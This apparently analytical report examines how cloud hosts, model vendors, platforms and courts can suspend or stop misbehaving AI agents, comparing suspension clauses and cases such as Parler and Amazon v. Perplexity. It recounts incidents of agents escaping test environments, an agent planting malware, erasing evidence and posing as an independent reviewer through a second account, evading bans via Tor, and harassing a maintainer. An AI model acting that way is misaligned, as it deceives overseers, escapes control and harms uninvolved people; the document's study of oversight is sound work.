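The decision to resume on 7 July is easier to criticise without hindsight. By then OpenAI had near-certain proof that agents could take administrator control of a server inside a supposedly isolated environment. It had closed the route they had used but had not shown that no others existed, and waiting longer would only have caused delay. On 6 July agents tried three times to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server and failed. OpenAI lists these attempts in its reconstruction but does not say whether anyone noticed them at the time. The decision to restart should have had its own standard of proof, with the burden on OpenAI to show that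 the environment was safe.

For its most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody had shown that it had to stop. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is weak evidence of how well the monitoring will work on new cases, because the company improved its detection methods after studying this one. OpenAI also does not say how often the monitor raises false alarms, each of which could now lead to a pause.

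A later incident suggests that deciding quickly is not enough to stop an agent quickly. On 20 September 2026, another OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training environment. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert came 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

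The Cloud Security Alliance's review of the Hugging Face attack covers preparations that could shorten this last stage. According to SANS, a security training company, these preparations include naming a human owner for each agent and authorising people in advance to shut it down. Faster detection would have helped much less in September because it could have saved at most 12 of the roughly 160 minutes between the first query and the stop.

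## Suspending a customer under a hosting or model contract

A hosting provider or model vendor that stops Fernhill's agent is cutting off a paying customer, whereas OpenAI could stop its own tests at any time. The company's right to cut Fernhill off comes from the contract Fernhill accepted when it opened the account. Such contracts normally include an acceptable-use policy, which lists what customers may not do, and a suspension clause, which sets out when the company may cut off service and how sure it has to be.

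### The suspension clauses compared

Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), publish their terms in full. Oracle's clause comes from a 2024 Law Insider copy of contracts for its NetSuite business software. OpenAI's comes from the May 2025 version of its business agreement. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, records that a newer version took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic's wording comes from a ConductAtlas summary of its commercial terms as of May 2026. *Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs, and Billing Separately*, a blog post, describes how Anthropic handles warnings.

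| Company | When it may suspend | Notice and time to fix | Customer's data | Closest standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | It "reasonably determine[s]" that use poses a security risk, could be fraudulent or is a material breach | Notice on suspension, then 30 days to fix most problems before termination | No promised retrieval after termination for cause | Reasonable suspicion for fraud, nearer probable cause for a breach |
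| Google Cloud | It "reasonably believes" this is needed to protect its services or other customers, or it suspects an intruder | 24 hours to correct other policy violations | Marked for deletion after nine months of suspension | Probable cause, or reasonable suspicion for an intruder |
| Oracle | It "believes" there is a significant threat, an illegal act or a policy violation | Advance notice where practicable | Available during the suspension | Honest belief |
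| OpenAI | The customer "violates" the agreement or policies, or a security emergency makes it necessary | Reasonable efforts to warn first, and 30 days to cure a breach before termination | Deleted within 30 days of termination, except abusive content | More likely than not |
| Anthropic | It has a "reasonable belief" that the customer broke the terms | Warnings in some cases | API logs kept about 30 days, flagged content up to two years | Probable cause |

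None of these contracts names a standard of proof, so the last column is approximate. In Maryland v. Pringle (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court described probable cause as a "reasonable ground for belief of guilt", which is close to the wording Google and Anthropic use. Oracle's clause leaves out "reasonably", so an honest but mistaken belief may be enough.

The claim a company has to believe matters as much as how firmly it has to believe it. AWS can suspend Fernhill if it determines only that Fernhill's use "could be fraudulent", and a few consistent warning signs would probably be enough for that. To suspend Fernhill for a material breach, AWS has to conclude that a breach actually occurred.

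The wording of OpenAI's business agreement is stricter. It does not mention what OpenAI believes, so in a dispute OpenAI would probably have to show that a violation was more likely than not. But Fernhill could not use this argument quickly, because the agreement calls for an attempt at informal settlement, which can last sixty days, and then arbitration. OpenAI's terms for individual users outside Europe are much looser. ConductAtlas quotes a clause that lets OpenAI suspend or delete an account if use "could cause risk or harm" to anyone.

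Google Cloud may skip its 24-hour wait when a customer breaches a separate list of restrictions, which includes any violation of the acceptable-use policy. Its other grounds for immediate suspension mainly concern its own services and customers. If Fernhill's agent flooded a booking system hosted elsewhere, Google would have to rely on the list of restrictions or wait a day, whereas AWS can act at once on a security risk to "any third party".

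An entire incident can last less than a day. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that rented large AWS servers in May 2026 to scan a network run by hobbyists. Members noticed the traffic and tried to distract the agent, but it kept going. After about 24 hours, its operator noticed the bill and shut it down.

A provider that is willing to wait can end a contract without proof of wrongdoing. AWS, for example, may terminate any customer's contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, and the customer then has another 30 days to retrieve its data if it has paid its bills. Evidence of wrongdoing lets AWS act faster, but a customer terminated for cause is not guaranteed time to retrieve its data.

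Both AWS and Google can terminate immediately if the problem cannot be fixed. Google added this power in September 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026). Until then, a Google customer in material breach had 30 days to cure it. The new wording covers an account opened under a false identity to commit fraud, but not Fernhill's careless goal, which an employee could rewrite in an afternoon.

A provider that wrongly suspends a customer pays very little. AWS excludes liability for lost profits and unavailable services, and caps other claims at the last twelve months' fees. If Fernhill pays $300 a month, the cap is $3,600, although losing its records would cost it $200,000. OpenAI has a similar cap but lifts it for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's terms make the customer bear the losses from a suspension.

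### Do the contracts address agents?

OpenAI and Google now mention AI agents in their terms, but neither has created a separate ground for stopping one. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users of its agentic features responsible for what the agents do and for supervising them as closely as the possible consequences warrant. Google extended its use restrictions to AI agents in October, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*. Google could already suspend customers immediately for breaching those restrictions, so that power probably covers agents now.

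A duty to supervise could make a breach easier to prove. If nobody at Fernhill read the agent's messages for three weeks, that would be a failure of oversight whether or not anyone intended harassment. But OpenAI's clause concerns its own agentic features, so it may not cover an agent that Fernhill assembled from open-source software.

AWS's terms have a similar effect without mentioning AI. Customers are responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, authorised or not, unless AWS's own breach caused it. AWS therefore does not have to find out whether someone hijacked Fernhill's agent before suspending it.

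### Parler v. Amazon Web Services

The best-known court case about a host's decision to suspend a customer involved human users. Parler, a social network with little moderation, ran on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. On 9 January 2021, three days after a mob attacked the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend the account just before midnight the next day. Parler sued on 11 January and asked a federal court in Seattle to restore its service while the case continued. It argued that the contract gave it 30 days to cure a breach, and that Amazon had conspired with Parler's competitor Twitter.

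Amazon showed that it had sent Parler more than a hundred examples of violent posts since November, including some that called for killing public officials. Amazon also told the court that Parler's chief executive had admitted to a backlog of 26,000 unreviewed reports.

Judge Barbara Rothstein refused the injunction on 21 January. A separate clause let Amazon suspend or terminate immediately, without waiting the 30 days, and Parler had not denied that it was in breach. She called the evidence of a conspiracy "dwindlingly slight". Parler said the shutdown threatened its existence, but it had conceded that money could compensate for much of the harm. She also rejected the idea that the public interest favoured making Amazon host violent posts in the meantime.

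The ruling is of limited help to hosts. Parler did not deny the breach, so the judge never had to decide how much proof Amazon needed. An operator like Fernhill might well deny everything at first. Parler's posts were also public, so anyone could check them, whereas most of the evidence against an agent is in private logs. The judge also did not decide who would win at trial, and Parler dropped the federal case that March and sued in state court instead.

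In 2021, the AWS contract let Amazon terminate a customer immediately on any ground that justified suspension. Under the June 2026 terms, those grounds justify termination only if the customer cannot remedy the problem or has not done so within 30 days of the suspension. Amazon could still suspend a customer like Parler overnight, but it would usually have to wait before closing the account.

### The host's procedure

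A host can build a good case within an hour if it works in a fixed order. Suppose the booking company complains to Fernhill's host at 02:40, giving the times and addresses of two bursts of queries.

1. The host checks the complaint against its own telemetry, meaning the records its network produces automatically. These list the source, destination, time and size of each connection. Staff also confirm that the address belonged to Fernhill at the time and look for unfamiliar logins before the bursts.
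2. The host saves those logs and takes a snapshot, a copy of the server's disk and, if possible, its working memory. It records who made each copy and when, along with a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file.
3. The host cuts the server's outbound access, or only its access to the booking systems if that is enough.
4. The host notifies Fernhill by telephone or at an email address that does not depend on the server. The notice gives the times of the bursts, the contract term, the measure taken and a deadline for a reply.
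5. The host suspends the server if the agent gets around the block, or if the deadline passes and the danger remains.
6. The host restores service once Fernhill has fixed the cause, or terminates the account if Fernhill will not or cannot fix it.

Fernhill's agent wakes every thirty minutes, so the host should try to finish the first three steps before the next wake-up. If the harm is severe, the host should cut network access before taking the snapshot. Cutting access takes seconds and leaves the memory intact.

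If suspending a customer shuts down their server, the host should copy the server's memory first, because shutting it down erases the memory. Suspending a Google Cloud project shuts down its workloads, according to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*. TrendAI Research's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes a criminal who used an AI agent to run a small botnet in the spring of 2026. His command server wrote nothing to disk, so a host that switched it off would have lost the server's record of the infected computers.

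The same case shows that one host can do little to stop a determined operator. The agent set up a replacement server in six minutes, and all the infected computers had reconnected two hours and forty minutes after it began. TrendAI Research recommends combining server removal with network-level blocks and monitoring for attempts to reconnect. The model vendor could also have suspended the account behind the agent, which was doing all the operator's coding, but he could then have tried another model.

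A host can also stop an agent from adding servers while leaving it running. Google Cloud lets resellers suspend a customer so that it can't create new virtual machines but can still use existing ones. A control like this would have limited the damage from the agent that scanned the hobby network, because the agent launched duplicate servers each time a deployment failed.

A host that terminates Fernhill should keep the snapshot until the time for disputing the decision has passed, and should give Fernhill a copy of its records. OpenAI deletes a customer's content within 30 days of termination but may keep abusive content. A vendor following that rule could keep the messages that incriminate Fernhill and delete the hostile email that would clear it. Google allows more time. It marks a suspended project for deletion after nine months and deletes it about 30 days later, though it deletes some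 stored files much sooner.

### What a host may inspect

A host can confirm a flood of queries from traffic records alone, but someone has to read the messages to confirm harassment, and the host may have neither the means nor the right to do so.

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a law review note on government oversight of AI computing, describes technical limits on what a cloud company can see. AWS, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt stored data with keys that the cloud company does not hold. They also sell confidential computing, in which special hardware hides data from the cloud company even while a program is using it. If Fernhill encrypted its server's disk with its own key, the host could copy the disk but would need that key to read it.

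Privacy promises also limit what a host may examine. AWS promises not to access customers' content except as necessary to provide its services or comply with the law. But it also reserves the right in its acceptable-use policy to investigate suspected violations, as Lu notes, so how far it may look is debatable. Google Cloud states more clearly that it may review a customer's applications and data when it investigates a possible violation. A host that is unsure of its rights can make the snapshot, seal it, and open it only with Fernhill's permission or a court order.

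Model vendors have better access to customers' content than hosts do because their models normally need readable text. OpenAI may use customers' content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Google may log prompts for review when its automated tools detect possible misuse of its generative AI services. The model vendor can therefore check the clinic manager's complaint more easily than the host can, while the host is better placed to check the booking company's complaint.

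American hosts also have to consider the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government but does not restrict private companies. If a host searches Fernhill's server for its own reasons and finds evidence of a crime, the police may generally look at the same evidence without a warrant. But if the host searches mainly to help the police, a court may treat it as an agent of the government and apply the Fourth Amendment to the search.

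Lu explains that appeals courts use different tests to decide whether a company's search counts as a government search. Several consider whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the government or to serve its own purposes. Others consider whether the government compelled the search, cooperated in it, or had the company perform a public function.

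Technology companies have usually passed these tests in cases about child abuse images. In United States v. Bebris, a bare statement from Facebook that it had "an independent business purpose" for monitoring was enough. In United States v. Miller, Google was not a government agent even though the law required it to report such images, because no law required it to search for them. A host that investigates a complaint under its acceptable-use policy could make the same argument, but it would be much weaker if a police officer had asked the host to open Fernhill's files.

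When software flags a file and no employee looks at it, the Ninth and Tenth Circuits have treated the government's viewing of the file as a new search, but the Fifth and Sixth Circuits have disagreed. An employee should therefore review anything the host intends to hand over and write down the business reason for the review before anyone calls the police. A mistake would mainly endanger a later prosecution, because a court might exclude the evidence, and would not by itself make the suspension a breach of contract.

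AWS may terminate a customer's account immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", but it discloses the customer's content to a government only when the law or a binding order requires it. An informal request could therefore be enough to shut down Fernhill's agent, but not to obtain its files.

### Documented mistakes

Most of the known cases come from customers who complained in public, so they don't show how often companies make mistakes. They are better evidence of how hard it can be to get a mistake corrected.

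CIO Influence reports that Google repeatedly suspended the cloud account of SSLMate, a company that manages security certificates for websites. On the last occasion, Google cited a violation of its terms. SSLMate's founder, Andrew Ayer, appealed, and two days later received an automated notice that the suspension was complete. Google restored the account after he described the problem on social media. The suspensions were unjustified, and they also did not reliably cut off access, since one customer's connection kept working through all of them even though it depended on the suspended project.

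A suspension can also lock customers out of what they need to fix or contest the problem, as two customers reported on Google's forum. In April 2026, *Urgent* (vince5959, 2026) reported that Google had suspended a project because of a hijacking. The customer accepted that there was a security problem but could no longer get into the project to revoke the stolen keys. In May, Tanveer116004 (2026) reported that Google had suspended a live service for activity "consistent with hijacked resources". This customer suspected a false alarm because there were no unexpected charges, which is weak evidence, since an intruder can misuse a server without running up a bill. The customer could not check the logs for better evidence because the suspension had blocked access to them.

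That lockout conflicts with Google's appeal process, because a customer who has lost all access can do almost none of what Google asks. Google Cloud expects an appeal to explain what caused the problem, whether it was intentional and what the customer has done to fix it. It advises customers with leaked credentials to review the account's activity, revoke the credentials and delete any unauthorised machines.

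Less is known about OpenAI's mistaken suspensions of June 2026. VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT is deactivating accounts without warning, even $200 Pro subscribers* (2026) mentions a wave of complaints from paying users at the end of that month. One user got the account back a week later with an apology for a wrongful ban, but on the free plan instead of the paid one. That is good evidence of one error by OpenAI, but the cause and the number of other users it suspended by mistake are unknown.

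More complaints followed on 7 November, when several ChatGPT users wrote that they had lost their accounts without warning and that OpenAI had rejected their appeals within minutes. One said that OpenAI rejected a detailed second appeal in about a minute. OpenAI had not explained the suspensions by the next day. Some or all of them may have been justified, but nobody could have checked the evidence in a minute.

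### Speed and due process

Under these contracts, the same company investigates the customer, decides the case and hears the appeal. Critics object that this process lacks due process, the fair procedure that the US Constitution requires when the government takes away someone's liberty or property. The requirement does not apply to a private host, but it is a useful comparison.

Due process sometimes allows a suspension before a hearing. In Barry v. Barchi (1979), New York officials suspended a racehorse trainer after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The U.S. Supreme Court held that probable cause was enough for an interim suspension without a prior hearing, but that the state had violated the trainer's rights by not assuring him a prompt hearing afterwards. By that standard, a host can cut off Fernhill's agent based on matching traffic records, but it must then give Fernhill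 a prompt chance to respond.

Requiring a court's permission first would be much slower. Even Parler's urgent request took ten days. An agent doing $2,000 of damage an hour would do $480,000 in that time.

The longer an appeal takes, the more proof a host needs before suspending a customer. In the earlier example, a one-hour pause that might prevent $50,000 of harm was worthwhile at a probability of about 1%. Google usually answers appeals within two business days, according to its help page. If a wrongful suspension lasts 48 hours at $500 an hour, it costs Fernhill $24,000, and the threshold rises to 32%. If the wait spans a weekend, from Friday evening to Tuesday evening, the suspension costs $48,000 and the threshold is 49%. A host that wants to act on weak evidence must be able to correct its mistakes within hours.

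The case for fast contractual action is strong when the first measure is narrow and a person reviews it the same day, but weak when software both suspends a whole account and rejects the appeal. Google recognised part of this problem some years ago when it planned to offer round-the-clock chat support to customers who received account notices, as Li reported in 9to5Google. Faster replies would be more useful if suspended customers could also read their logs and revoke their keys.

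Private discretion also allows a host to do nothing. All five clauses permit suspension but do not require it, so the Dutch host that ignored most of its abuse reports could easily have complied with any of them.

Attackers can also exploit automatic suspension. *Google Intrusion Detection Problems*, an older blog post by a Google customer, describes how an attacker could break into one server, send obvious attacks from it, and wait for Google's systems to take the whole company offline. A hostile email might be enough to make an AI agent start such attacks. A host could stop them and keep the rest of the company running by blocking only the affected server's outbound traffic, as Modal could have done with its customer's application.

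## Blocking an agent's accounts on a platform

The business social network where Fernhill's agent has a profile can close that profile, but the agent could carry on by email and text message. Closing an account stops an agent only if the agent depends on that account and cannot open another.

This limit also makes mistakes less harmful. Fernhill's support email would keep running without the profile, so the social network needs less proof than a host would need to switch off the server. It would need more proof if the account were the whole business, as it is for many marketplace sellers.

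### What a platform's records can prove

A platform has detailed records of what happens on its own service. The social network can see when someone created Fernhill's profile, which network address they used, and what the profile sent and when. If the clinic manager reports a message, staff can find it in seconds, whereas a host might be unable to read it.

Proving that two accounts belong to the same agent is much harder. Suppose 1,000 new accounts each join an argument to defend another account, and 20 of them are fakes run by the same agent as the account they defend. The platform looks for cases where both accounts connected through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. This check flags 16 of the 20 fakes and ten of the 980 honest accounts, so a match raises the probability that an account is fake from 2% to about 62%. That is enough to hide a comment while staff investigate,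 but if the platform closed all 26 matching accounts, ten would belong to honest people who value their privacy.

Timing can suggest that software is running an account, since few people post every half hour for three days. But timing doesn't show which model wrote the posts, and false sign-up details can hide the operator. People also pretend to be agents. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* notes that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a lot of activity from people posing as AI.

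For most decisions, a platform does not need to establish whether an account is automated or who operates it. Forty hostile messages break a rule against harassment whether a person or a program wrote them. Proof of automation matters if the platform forbids automated accounts, and the operator's identity matters if the platform wants someone to turn the agent off.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

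In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request (a proposed code change) on the code-sharing platform GitHub to make a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the request. Moth reports in *An AI Agent Got Its Code Rejected* that this took less than 40 minutes and that the project requires contributors to show that a human understands their code. Within hours, the agent had published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of "gatekeeping", and the account linked to it in a reply to the closure.

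Shambaugh had enough evidence to close the request almost immediately. Willison (2026) describes the change as clearly AI-generated and notes that the crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on the account's profile suggested it ran on OpenClaw. Emoji would be weak grounds for a ban, but closing a request requires less evidence because it does little harm to a human contributor, who can reply and explain the code.

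The attack made the case more serious, but the AI Incident Database's *GitHub users* page records that nobody had identified the operator or the underlying model. News coverage was not a reliable substitute for GitHub's own records, since Ars Technica withdrew an article about the dispute that contained quotes made up by AI.

GitHub could prove that the account had posted the link, but not that the blog post was unlawful. Shambaugh disputed some of the post's claims and said it could damage his reputation and mislead readers or other agents. Much of the post was opinion about his motives. A defamation claim would depend on whether the post's factual statements were false, which GitHub could not determine from account records.

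The post was also on the agent's own website. GitHub could have suspended the account and removed the link, but the post would have stayed up, and the agent could have written another. The evidence justified closing the request and blocking the account from the project. It also justified hiding the link if the link broke GitHub's rules on harassment. A permanent ban would have needed more than one hostile post. Shambaugh would have had to ask the operator, whom nobody could name, or the website's host to take down the post.

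### The UK AI Security Institute test

GitHub had much stronger evidence available in July 2026, when an agent tried to plant malware in the myNetwork project. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could break into a simulated network. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the model vendors' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in keywords and network records.

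The agent opened a GitHub account as miraholt31 and submitted a pull request that supposedly fixed a crash. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the code would install malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent argued back, writing in one reply, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, 2026). It also rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence, according to The Record, and claimed that the malicious part was an accidental leftover.

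The same agent then used a second account, lbrandt-dev, to announce that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. According to a summary of the model's reasoning in AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the model planned to post this comment a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that the support would look independent.

Demir didn't realise that he was arguing with an AI agent, and the two accounts made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, and confirmed with Claude's help that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request. Such tests need good isolation, because the agent briefly had access to a sandbox in which a suspicious user ran its code.

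If the platform had counted opinions, the agent would have won by two accounts to one. The code was far better evidence, because anyone with the skill could test what it did, regardless of who had submitted it. A platform that keeps earlier versions can also recover code that someone has tried to erase. The platform could have suspended miraholt31 based on the code without knowing that lbrandt-dev was a fake, that Mythos 5 was involved or that a government institute was the operator.

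The age of an account affects how much proof a suspension needs. Suppose the malware would do $20,000 of damage to other projects the account might attack next. Suspending a new account with no other work might cost an innocent owner $200, so the threshold is 200 / 20,200, or about 1%. If the account belongs to a programmer who has used it for ten years and would lose $20,000 of work, the threshold is 50%. An intruder might have taken over the older account, so before suspending it, the platform could block it from submitting code and contact the owner.

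GitHub suspended one of the agent's accounts over several malicious projects it had created. The agent appealed, so the suspension must have come while the test was still running. The suspension did not stop the agents, which used Tor and other proxy services to create fake accounts. The agent that Demir had challenged considered adopting a new identity. One agent also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. An agent could therefore have several GitHub accounts, and later agents could take them over.

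AISI stopped the agents on 28 July, after its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They could do this because they controlled the machines and had transcripts of what the agents had done. AISI informed GitHub before disclosing the incident on 4 August. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms, and the two organisations removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users involved.

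The timeline of the most serious run covers 34.5 hours, so a platform that took two days to review a report would have acted too late. A faster suspension would have helped, but myNetwork's main protection was a stranger who read the code carefully. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns an agent acting at a customer's request, whereas neither GitHub project wanted the agent there and no user had asked it to come. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. As Educated Guesswork explains, a browser agent like this acts as the user and uses the same links and buttons, whether or not the website wants it there. The Amazon account belongs to a real customer who wants the purchase.

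| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Amazon identifies and blocks Comet's assistant, and Perplexity gets around the block |
| 31 October 2025 | Amazon demands that Perplexity stop |
| November 2025 | Amazon sues under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws |
| March 2026 | A district judge bars the assistant from Amazon's store, but an appeals court suspends the order |
| 4 August 2026 | The appeals court cancels the order |
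| 10 September 2026 | The appeals court rejects Amazon's further attempt to restore it |
| 21 September 2026 | Amazon files an amended complaint |
| 27 September 2027 | Trial date, as the judge set it in May 2026 |

Amazon had strong evidence of what the software was. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, its lawyer Kaba (2025) wrote that Amazon had identified Comet's automated activity even though the browser presented itself as Google Chrome, and that within 24 hours of Amazon's block, Perplexity released a version that evaded it. Perplexity had also declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

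The evidence of harm was weaker. Kaba argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, and cited reports that attackers could hijack it. These are reasonable concerns, but the letter does not describe a customer who lost money. The most concrete loss it describes is Amazon's cost of tracing and blocking the assistant.

In March, Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon would probably win and granted an injunction, though she thought the question was close. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed. It concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the help of a tool, so Perplexity had probably not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the court based this on how the software works. The browser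 runs on the user's computer and contacts Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon directly.

Kaba had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the same court ruled against a company that kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook blocked it and sent a warning letter. The judges distinguished that case because this time the users themselves gained access. They were also reluctant to expand a criminal statute so that ordinary customers could become criminals for using an agent.

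McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the ruling is narrow. It does not give agents a right to use any platform they like. The court left other kinds of claims open and did not decide whether Amazon may use technical blocks. A footnote also preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users.

Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon has since amended its complaint to rely on contract law instead of hacking law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with its own servers' behavior. Because the August ruling depended on how those servers worked, the accusation could matter a great deal if Amazon proves it. No injunction currently keeps Comet out of the store, and whether Amazon's terms can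 do so is unresolved.

Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. From 20 September, customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an unauthorised agent had broken Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon could enforce its rule against unauthorised agents without settling that dispute, because it only had to know that Muse was the software using the account.

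Blocking the agent was also much milder than suspending the customer's account, because the customer could still shop without the agent. Suspension would punish someone who may have thought using an assistant was allowed, so it should require evidence that the customer ignored a clear warning.

A rule that requires no proof of harm is easy to misuse. Amazon objects that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages, so it has a commercial reason to exclude even safe ones. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman accepts that website owners need a way to fend off hostile attacks but warns that they will claim more power than they need.

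Fernhill could not rely on the ruling as Perplexity did. Fernhill is the user of its agent, so under the court's reasoning it would probably be the one accessing the booking systems. A booking company that had told Fernhill to stay out might have a stronger hacking claim against it than Amazon had against Perplexity, although the court did not consider such a case.

### Reasons, complaints and outside review

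A platform in the United States can largely write its own procedure for removing an account. Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a provider that removes content or suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms must then give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts the provider relied on, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. The duty applies only if the provider has the user's electronic contact details, and it doesn't cover deceptive, high-volume commercial content such as spam.

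If the agent manages the mailbox used to open the account, the statement may reach only the agent, and Fernhill's staff could miss it. A platform that allows agents could require a separate contact address for a person. Detailed reasons can also help a malicious operator evade detection next time, but a platform can usually list the offending messages and their times without explaining how it found them.

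Article 20 requires online platforms to offer a free complaints system for at least six months after the decision. Platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for very complex disputes, and its decision does not bind the platform. Articles 20, 21 and 23 do not apply to most small companies.

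These periods are long for a business. Suppose the profile earns Fernhill $50 a day, and removing it would prevent $500 of harm if the accusation is true. If the platform corrects mistakes within a day, a mistake costs Fernhill at most $50, and the platform can act when the accusation is about 9% likely to be true. If Fernhill has to wait 90 days, a mistake costs $4,500, and the accusation must be 90% likely to be true.

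### Article 23 at machine speed

Article 23 of the Act requires a platform to suspend, for a reasonable period and after a warning, any user who frequently provides manifestly illegal content. The platform must weigh the same factors as for people who send unfounded notices, including what share of the items the user posted were illegal. According to the Act's preamble, content is manifestly illegal when a layperson could see that it is illegal without any substantive analysis.

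An agent can meet the frequency test within minutes, but giving its operator time to respond to a warning also gives the agent time to keep posting. Suppose an agent posts one illegal threat a minute. If the platform warns it after the tenth and gives the operator an hour to respond, the agent will have posted 70 threats before the suspension. The Act sets no minimum time between warning and suspension, so the platform could suspend the account at the eleventh threat, but the operator would then have no real chance to respond. A better approach is to block the account from posting when the warning goes out, and lift the block if the operator fixes the problem.

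The share of illegal posts is a poor measure for agents, because an agent can easily lower it by publishing many harmless posts. Fifty threats among 10,000 harmless posts are only 0.5% of the total. The operator can also spread the threats over fifty accounts, so that each account posts only one. Because Article 23 applies to users, a platform can add up the posts from several accounts, but only if it can show that the accounts belong to the same user.

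Manifest illegality is even harder to establish. The post about Shambaugh was not obviously illegal. The code submitted to myNetwork was dangerous, but a layperson could not have seen that, and even Demir had doubts until he tested it. Comet's assistant was placing ordinary orders. None of the three cases would clearly have triggered the duty to suspend.

But Article 23 sets out when a platform must suspend someone, and does not prevent it from acting sooner under its own terms. Article 14 requires the platform to apply those terms diligently, objectively and proportionately. A platform can therefore freeze an account at once over a single piece of malware, as long as it gives reasons and reviews any complaint. Acting under the terms is the useful option against fast-moving agents, though most of the protection against mistakes comes after the account is frozen.

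### Mistaken bans and appeals

The best published figures on platforms' mistakes come from disputed decisions. According to the European Commission, outside dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The disputes cover content moderation in general, so they are only indirect evidence about automated bans on accounts.

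An overturn rate is also different from an error rate. Suppose a platform suspends 1,000 accounts, 100 of the owners appeal, and 52 win. If the reviewers were right, at least 5.2% of the suspensions were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because some innocent owners give up or never find the appeal form. It could be close to 5.2% if the guilty rarely appeal. A platform could estimate the true figure by having staff review a random sample of its suspensions, including those that nobody challenged.

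Some owners may be unable to appeal at all. *GitHub Suspended My Account Without Warning* (Hamza's Legacy, 2026) describes how a software engineer lost access to GitHub in May 2026 while editing a file. The suspension notice gave no specific reason, and its link to customer support led to a login page that sent the engineer back to the notice. This is one person's unverified report, and the suspension may have been justified. But if the link worked as described, GitHub would never have counted the case as an appeal.

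Agents can slow down appeals for everyone else. The agent in AISI's test appealed without prompting from its operator, and an agent with many suspended accounts could appeal each suspension. If it appeals 1,000 suspensions and a person spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take about 167 hours. Article 23's rule against repeated unfounded notices also covers unfounded complaints, but the platform must again show that the accounts share a user.

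A platform could sort the queue by asking for something an honest owner can easily provide, such as a reply from a long-established email address or a short call with the person responsible. Either would also put the platform in touch with someone who can switch the agent off.

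## Court orders and seizures against botnets

A host or platform can cut off an agent under its terms of service, but it can also refuse. A court can order several companies to act at the same time, including those that would prefer to keep the customer. Government agencies and Microsoft have used court orders against botnets since at least 2009. These cases are good evidence of how much proof judges require before a shutdown and how long that proof takes to collect.

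### Building the case against Pricewert

In June 2009 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, asked a federal judge to order Pricewert disconnected from the internet. Pricewert was a hosting company that did business as 3FN and kept many of its servers in San Jose, California.

The investigation started at a different host, McColo. Sean Zadig, a NASA agent, traced break-ins on NASA's computers to the company and copied several of its servers under a search warrant. One server held chat logs in Russian. According to the FTC's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2009), Pricewert's staff were discussing botnets with customers in these logs, and one customer claimed to have reached 200,000 hijacked computers that day.

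The FTC then collected sworn declarations, which are written statements whose authors can face prosecution for lying.

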